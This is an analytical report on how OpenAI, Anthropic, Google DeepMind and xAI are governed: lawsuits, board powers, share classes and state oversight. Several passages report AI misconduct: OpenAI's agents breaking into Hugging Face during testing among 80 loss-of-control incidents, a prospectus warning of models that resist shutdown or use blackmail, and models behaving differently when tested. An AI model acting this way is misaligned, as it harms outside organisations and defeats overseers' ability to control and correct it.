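In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the two attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The group argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit only formally in control. On the day the recapitalization closed, it called the outcome "impermissible".

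The two groups disagree mainly about whether written powers matter much when these directors hold them. If Public Citizen is right that control was already a formality, clauses about who appoints whom can't restore it. Its view explains the overlapping boards well, but not the appointment of Christiano, since the Foundation could easily have chosen someone less critical. Not For Private Gain's more hopeful reading depends on directors and state officials using their powers when doing so is expensive.

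### Which powers anyone has used in public

| Power | Who holds it | Public use by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint the PBC's directors | The Foundation | Vélez and Vince, July 2026 |
| Remove the PBC's directors | The Foundation, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote | None known |
| Veto a change of mission, a sale or new voting shares | The Foundation | None known |
| Halt a release or demand safeguards | The Safety and Security Committee | None known |
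| Investigate OpenAI and sue it under general state law | The attorneys general | California's subpoena in September 2026 and its lawsuit in November |
| Enforce the MOU in court | California's attorney general | None known |

California's subpoena was part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta could have opened such an investigation without the MOU.

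On 28 September, OpenAI announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to the company and its researchers and does not mention the committee. Kolter and his colleagues may have been involved in private, or managers may have expected them to block the release. Outsiders could see the committee use its power only if it stopped a model that OpenAI's managers wanted to release, and OpenAI has disclosed no such case.

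## Who can take a lab to court over its mission

If OpenAI's directors neglected its mission, most people who objected could not ask a judge to stop them, because courts hear a claim only from someone with a legally recognised interest in it, a requirement called standing. Musk had standing as a donor but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. That November, California's attorney general and a group of nonprofits sued under business conduct laws that apply to any company, whatever its mission.

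### Who has standing

| Person | What they can ask a court to do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general | Enforce a charity's purpose or remove its directors | Officials choose which cases to bring |
| Director of a charity | Enforce its purpose or remove another director | The right belongs to current directors |
| Donor | Enforce the terms of a gift | The gift must have had a specific purpose |
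| PBC shareholder | Review how the directors balanced profit and purpose | 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
| Former employee or member of the public | Nothing, as far as the mission is concerned | They can only petition the attorney general |

A charitable trust exists when someone holds property that must serve a charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce one in California, where OpenAI is based. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because one office could not practically do all the enforcement. The court still excluded the general public, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sets out this history in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, her January 2026 ruling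 in Musk's case.

OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. If every beneficiary of a charity could sue, anyone on Earth could challenge any product OpenAI released.

Former employees often know more than outsiders about whether a lab keeps its promises, but their past employment gives them no legal interest in the charity's assets. Some former OpenAI staff asked to submit a brief in Musk's case. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* because the brief made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. Former staff can still testify if someone with standing calls them. They can also petition the attorney general, as a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations did in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but the attorney general doesn't have to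 act.

Staff who keep their shares may also be able to sue as shareholders. At OpenAI, they would need to own 2% of the company. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own more than that, but hardly any individual does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, may be an exception. He revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP. That was around 3.5% of the company at the time.

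A stock-market listing greatly lowers the shareholding needed to sue a PBC's directors over its mission. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, about 18,000 shares would be worth the required $2 million. Going public therefore gives many more people, probably including former employees, the right to sue, though they would still have to overcome the law's deference to directors.

### How Musk qualified

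Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024 with 26 claims. Three were derivative claims, in which someone sues on an organisation's behalf and the organisation receives any money recovered. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these because Musk had no standing to sue for the nonprofit. She let him sue as a donor over the terms of his own gifts.

Her January 2026 ruling relied partly on a 2005 California case about a donor who endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university failed to appoint a qualified professor, and the court let the donor sue. A gift creates a charitable trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for an organisation's general purposes.

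Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. The ruling shows that this included $12.7 million for office rent, so rent can't explain why some accounts put his total at about $45 million. He said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, sharing its technology publicly. OpenAI replied that he had given the money for its general purposes. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

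Neither condition was about safety. If Musk had won, the court would have found that OpenAI broke promises about its legal form and openness, not that it built AI carelessly. Some safety researchers would even consider it dangerous to release a very powerful model openly, because its maker could not withdraw it.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at an intermediary that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the objection because accepting it would have left many charitable trusts without a donor able to enforce them.

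California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025. His office said Musk had not shown that the suit served the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *California Declines to Back Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It also worried that he wanted OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, because a group he led had offered $97 billion for them that February. The state allowed OpenAI's recapitalization in October, but it wrote in the memorandum of understanding that this would have "no impact on any other case" (Herszenhorn and Ghaffary, 2025, *Musk's lawyer vows continued legal battle to unwind OpenAI restructuring*), so Musk could continue his suit.

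### The evidence about the founders' promises

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring and called it a "toss-up" whether the company had made legally binding promises to Musk. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated she would have been inclined to block the restructuring if Musk's gifts had clearly created a trust.

The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's personal files. In September 2017, after Musk threatened to stop his donations, Altman told him he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances. In November, Brockman and Sutskever met Musk and discussed raising more donations. Brockman then wrote privately that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit benefit corporation. He added that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie".

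Brockman had also asked himself that September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was thinking about personal wealth while he helped decide OpenAI's form, but it may not have been his main reason, because he wrote repeatedly in the same notes that he wanted to escape Musk's control. OpenAI created its for-profit company 16 months after the November meeting, and Musk himself had sought majority ownership of such a company. A jury could reasonably have believed either side about who had misled whom.

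Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of the trust. To win, he had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach and gave substantial help. In March 2018, when Altman told the company about a planned commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The message shows that Scott saw a possible conflict with the donors' expectations, but it gives no sign that he knew of any binding condition on their gifts.

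### What Musk wanted from the court

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026, according to a brief by OpenAI (2026), he had asked only that the nonprofit pay him personally more than $100 billion. That would have taken most of the wealth of the charity his lawsuit was meant to protect. His damages expert reached the figure by multiplying the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, and then by the fraction of that share's value that the expert attributed to Musk.

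On 7 April, Musk instead asked the court to return all wrongful gains to the nonprofit. He also wanted it to:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs
- undo the October 2025 recapitalization
- hold OpenAI to its original commitments in future product releases, fundraising and transactions

OpenAI replied that he was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and that California law lets only a director, enough members or the attorney general seek to remove a director. It also argued that a judge would have to supervise its business decisions indefinitely, and that the attorneys general already had that role. OpenAI had an interest in making these arguments, but the need for indefinite supervision is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a court to enforce a mission. A judge can order a company to return money and then close the case,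 but deciding whether each new model benefits humanity would take expertise that courts lack, and the case might never end.

### The trial and verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense) against OpenAI and its leaders, and the aiding claim against Microsoft. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April, and the jury heard about three weeks of evidence.

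Some testimony concerned safety, including Murati's account of the safety review and Campbell's doubts about the new directors. The Daily Journal reports that Musk's lawyers used Altman's dismissal to question his integrity and commitment to the mission. The jury did not have to decide whether these witnesses were right.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and they answered only the first question on the verdict form. The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, so Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. He said that investment had removed the profit caps, but it was capped too.

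There was good evidence that Musk had known earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. After the press covered the launch, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk could reply that Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", although the caps allowed them to receive more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit got any of the remainder. Nothing in the evidence before Gonzalez Rogers in January suggested that Altman had told Musk either the size of the caps or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit. But Musk had publicly said that a company had captured the charity, so he had reason to ask about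 these things, and the jury's answer is hard to fault.

The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have decided differently. She adopted its verdict that day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision "substantive", while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit a "technical" defence. Savitt has a point, because the jurors rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, but they did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

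Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). This is an exaggeration, because the verdict concerned when one donor learned certain facts. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence.

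### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His complaint centres on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No court has ruled on his allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

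Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Critics make a similar argument about the effects of outside capital. But a court could decide both claims without accepting his explanation, since a company can mislead the public or run unsafe tests for many reasons, including incompetence.

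He also said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing in these incidents, but nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks.

The state is asking for court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting misleading statements to customers instead could produce a much larger sum. Even so, the court orders would probably matter most to a company of OpenAI's size. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting.

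OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found, according to The Vanguard USA. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. His reply does not answer the legal claims, because California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. It is a better answer to the allegation about culture. If labs with different owners and legal forms all lose control of their agents, the technology or the race between labs may be more to blame than anything specific to OpenAI.

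Neither claim, as IBTimes UK describes them, depends on the MOU. Bonta could have brought them against any AI company, even one that had never been a charity. He may have found general law easier to use, because proving that directors broke the MOU by weighing profit in a safety decision would require knowing what they had considered. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition have separately asked him to check whether the Foundation is keeping its promises in the MOU, according to the Economic Security Project.

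Other states are also suing OpenAI. Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. They want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

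### The nonprofits' suit against five labs

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. The nonprofits want the court to ban these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies' practices endanger the public and violate California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI.

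The complaint quotes the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. It also cites a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law could help the nonprofits with past incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but they would still have to persuade a judge that future models are dangerous enough to ban.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits don't have to show that they may enforce anyone's mission, but to have standing they must, like any private plaintiff, have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The companies will probably dispute that this counts as a loss, since responding to new technology is part of what such groups do.

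An order to freeze development would also be hard to apply. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, or equally capable but much cheaper to run, and the judge would need a way to decide which changes the order allowed. Labs outside the case could continue, so the defendants can argue that a freeze would mainly help less careful competitors. The nonprofits can reasonably answer that a court can act only against the parties before it, and that the five defendants include most of the leading labs.

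### Questions the courts have left open

No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, or whether Microsoft helped it do so. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the finding that Musk sued too late, it will not need to decide these questions.

Donors' right to sue is also less secure than it appears from Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, because she is a federal judge interpreting California law and the state's own courts could read it more narrowly. Even a broad right would have limited use at OpenAI, because nearly all of its money came from investors. They bought a financial interest, and few would sue to make the company earn less. OpenAI therefore has few people with both a right to enforce its mission and a reason to do so.

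No Delaware court has yet ruled on a claim that a PBC's directors neglected the public benefit. It is also unclear whether California could reopen the recapitalization if the information Bonta relied on when he consented proved inaccurate. Investors have now put well over $100 billion into the new company, and a judge would be reluctant to undo the structure in which they own shares.

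## Labs without a nonprofit parent: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent. Its seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), so it had no charitable assets to convert and didn't need an attorney general's approval. It instead has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In 2026 the founders gave themselves a majority of the votes on most questions put to shareholders. Google DeepMind and xAI have neither a nonprofit parent nor a trust.

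### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

PBC law lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit but gives them little reason to do so. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust. It was worried about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who have no dealings with a company. A stranger harmed by an AI model, unlike a customer, never had the chance to bargain over its risks or refuse to buy it. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that managers had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

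The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised the trustees a majority within four years whether or not it reached those milestones. It also gave its newer investors a seat of their own. The trustees receive advance notice of certain decisions that could greatly change the company, but this notice does not let them block those decisions.

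Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust into its first investment documents in 2021, so its investors bought shares knowing that outsiders might later choose most of the board. That gave them less reason than OpenAI's investors to demand a new structure later.

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, whose trustees serve a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. That aim matches Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware allows such a trust to name its own enforcers, and Morley and colleagues explain that the LTBT names Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees simply approved whatever managers wanted, the company and those stockholders could sue them, but the public could not.

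Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

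Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The trustees and stockholders could change it together, as could the trustees and directors until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this last route as a failsafe and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

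*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details of the trust and had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold for stockholders to abolish the trust was closer to 60%, which a few large investors might have been able to reach, or 90%, which would have made abolishing it very hard. In the discussion of the essay, one reader wondered whether the trust was meant to free managers from shareholders' claims, not to restrain them. Another answered that public benefit corporation law already gives directors that freedom. The trust makes more sense as an attempt to influence how they use it.

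### Five classes of stock

In the summer of 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic's founders as "ceding control of their corporate board" to a team of experts. Three years later, Anthropic's plans to list on the stock market gave the founders much more control than that description suggests. The table summarises the classes of stock in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

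| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
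| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Classes T and F have one share each. The founders hold theirs through a company, Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how it votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders who agree can therefore decide any general vote, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

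After the listing, each founder also has 1.6% of the total voting power through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the Class F share, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

The founders' special share lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If only three were left, two of them could direct a majority of the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need to win elections in two different years to replace most of the directors. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends up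 with someone who has no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

### Counting seats on the board

Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will be a majority of the board. The usual summary, that the trust elects four of seven directors, overstates what the trustees can do alone.

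The trustees choose three of Anthropic's directors directly, and the other shareholders elect three more, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Head Topics used AI to condense news reports, so its account of the rule deserves some caution. It does fit with KSL's report that Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power.

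NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, themselves. If they decided he was neglecting safety, they would have to act through the board. They could replace their three directors with people willing to vote against him, but the founders could fill three other seats with people who would vote for him. Assuming a simple majority is enough, the seventh director would then decide the matter. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees could not appoint someone else without the founders' agreement. If the seat was empty, the vote would be tied and Amodei would keep his job.

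The founders' three directors also need the seventh director's support to win a vote. The founders' hold over that seat may be weaker than it looks, because most boards choose their own committees by majority vote. Unless Anthropic's rules prevent it, the trust's three directors and an independent-minded seventh could change the nominating committee's membership. In a serious dispute, the trustees would have to win over one person whom the founders had found acceptable.

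The OpenAI Foundation has a simpler power, because it appoints every director of OpenAI's business and needs nobody's consent. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was confident that his company could not repeat OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A sudden dismissal looks unlikely at Anthropic, since the trustees would first have to change the board's membership. But that delay would also give managers and staff time to organise against a well-founded dismissal.

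### Whether insiders can overrule the trust

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. According to the prospectus cover, employees get their own class of stock with votes on "certain limited matters", but the cover does not list them. If those matters include changes to the trust's powers, Anthropic has moved the 2023 failsafe from its investors to its employees.

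That would answer an earlier warning that investors could veto Anthropic's safety mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) attributed the warning to Harvard Law in June 2026, before the founders' share became public. Investors now have far less scope for a veto, since together they would hold only about 39% of the general votes.

The employees' role is harder to judge. In 2023 OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. A formal ballot at Anthropic could be calmer and might show that opinion was divided. It could also protect the trust, because founders who wanted to weaken it would have to persuade their staff. But employees with large shareholdings may see a costly safety decision much as investors do, and Class E lets them vote on limited matters even though they lack the trustees' financial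 independence.

### The people on the trust and the board

Mowshowitz's second criticism is that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Anthropic has announced that the Nobel Prize-winning economist Ben Bernanke is joining the trust. Anthropic also reports that the trustees chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

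Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the tests are good enough. That experience is relevant to AI safety, but an AI model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Directors without technical training would need good advice to recognise such a problem, and much of that advice would come from the managers they supervise. OpenAI has put more technical knowledge on its safety committee, which is chaired by a computer scientist and includes Christiano.

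### The listing and the bills that came with it

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing on 19 November 2026. Press reports called this a record, but the Los Angeles Times reported that SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its June listing. The totals may differ in whether they include extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.4 million shares, only roughly 1.4% of their holdings.

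The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had told buyers its governance could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit adds that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. Given these warnings, a shareholder who lost money because Anthropic held back a dangerous model would find it hard to claim that the risk had not been disclosed.

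The company was less definite about its purpose, writing "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Lawyers put sentences like this into prospectuses to prevent lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The sentence is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic plans to drift from its purpose, just as the warnings about lost profit are poor evidence that it will accept large losses for safety. Mowshowitz thought the document as a whole played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it.

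The founders' votes can't protect Anthropic from its suppliers. It has promised about $500 billion for chips and data-centre capacity, by the Los Angeles Times's count, under contracts it cannot cancel:

- $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary
- $114.5 billion to Google
- $110 billion to Amazon
- $44.9 billion to Microsoft
- the remainder to others

Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, though the newspaper notes that the figure depends on how one counts. Some of the contracts run for ten years, and $800 billion spread evenly over that time would be $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at the same pace, so it would have to keep growing to cover that amount even if it spent nothing on staff.

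Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power, are also among its largest investors. Class N stock would leave business partners like these with almost no votes, but it doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes them under their contracts. If the directors delayed a major model for six months to make it safer, no shareholder could remove the founders for it, but Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power on schedule.

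According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, out of $141 billion raised, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Its operating loss for those six months was $693 million. It could therefore afford a delay of some months more easily than OpenAI, which is losing much more and was struggling to close its latest funding round. Anthropic might not be able to afford a delay of several years.

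### The case for founder control, and against it

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure. Under the share structure, shareholders cannot vote him out, which makes his promise more believable when the pressure comes from them. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example of the pressure this structure removes. When Elon Musk offered a very high price for Twitter, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider more than the price. Anthropic's founders have further protection because a bidder would also need their votes.

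Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together for more than five years. Because the Class F share carries no financial stake, they could give away all their wealth and keep their control, and giving up most of the profit would leave them with less reason to pursue it.

The Los Angeles Times column calls the founders' control "designed to be impregnable" and asks what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. It also complains that public shareholders have no voice. If shareholders want profit and founders want safety, that matters more for the shareholders' savings than for the mission. But shareholders are sometimes the ones asking for safety. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who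 had raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. A structure that lets founders put safety ahead of investors' profits would also let them ignore investors' concerns about safety.

Competitors can also put pressure on founders who don't have to fear shareholders. Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in La Nación that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether Anthropic would rethink its guardrails as Chinese models took its customers. In February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He says Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company expects to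 lose to its rivals without such AI.

Two of Anthropic's safety researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, also left with public warnings before the listing. The founders' control and the trust clearly did not reassure everyone who worked there. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". He called this a governance issue, which is partly right, but Anthropic's choice of directors does not affect how fast OpenAI or Google moves.

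### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders sold their London research lab to Google in 2014 and spent years trying to regain some independence. They wanted a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They argued that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. The founders had little to bargain with, because they no longer owned the lab and it depended on Google for money and computing power. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote the Long-Term Benefit Trust into their investment documents at the start, when investors who disliked it could decline to invest.

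DeepMind has since merged with Google's other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. Its managers may care a great deal about safety, and many of its researchers work on it, but the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, has final authority. Alphabet is an ordinary company, and no outside body has a legal right to choose its directors on behalf of the public.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. This was awkward but legally consistent, because his lawsuit concerned a charity that had accepted donations, and xAI was never a charity. A company can drop a public purpose if its owners agree, and xAI had no trust or nonprofit parent that could object. It is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market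 listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times.

### What a nonprofit parent adds

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | What the directors must weigh | Public official who supervises the mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on other matters | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Anthropic | The LTBT and shareholders, with one seat that needs both sides' agreement | A balance on every matter | None |
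| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Value for Alphabet's stockholders | None |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Value for SpaceX's stockholders | None |

OpenAI's nonprofit parent gives state officials a reason to supervise the company's mission. Because charitable assets were involved, attorneys general could question OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year and demand changes. No official had to approve how the founders' share changed the balance of power between Anthropic's founders and the trust. California could still sue Anthropic under the general business laws it has used against OpenAI, but only shareholders with at least $2 million of stock could sue if Anthropic's directors neglected the mission.

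OpenAI also has a stricter rule for safety decisions. Its directors have promised to ignore shareholders' losses when making them, while Anthropic's may weigh those losses against the benefit of more testing. OpenAI's promise came from negotiations with the two states, so a nonprofit parent does not guarantee one, but the states could hardly have demanded it without a charity to protect.

Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's in one respect. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their only formal task is to choose and oversee directors. The OpenAI Foundation shares nine directors with the company it supervises and gains if the share price rises. A trust that could appoint four directors without the founders' consent would arguably be a stronger check than the Foundation has been so far.

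Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in how its wealth is committed to the public. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares that were worth close to $200 billion at the time of Musk's trial, and it must use them for charity. La Nación reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of what they own. At the opening price of $111.50, the founders' holdings were worth about $187 billion before subtracting the cost of exercising their options, which would make their pledge worth about $150 billion. The company's pledge would add around $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The total is larger on paper than the Foundation's stake, but much of it depends on the founders remaining willing to give their money away, whereas the Foundation's shares already belong to a charity.

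## How products and safety work compete for computing power, time and staff

Managers, rather than directors, usually decide how many chips a research team gets and how long a model stays in testing, and they often make these decisions every few months. The products that pay for a lab need the same chips, time and engineers as its safety research. OpenAI's choices are the best documented, partly through the company's own publications, but much of the other evidence comes from employees who would only speak anonymously.

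### The 20% pledge

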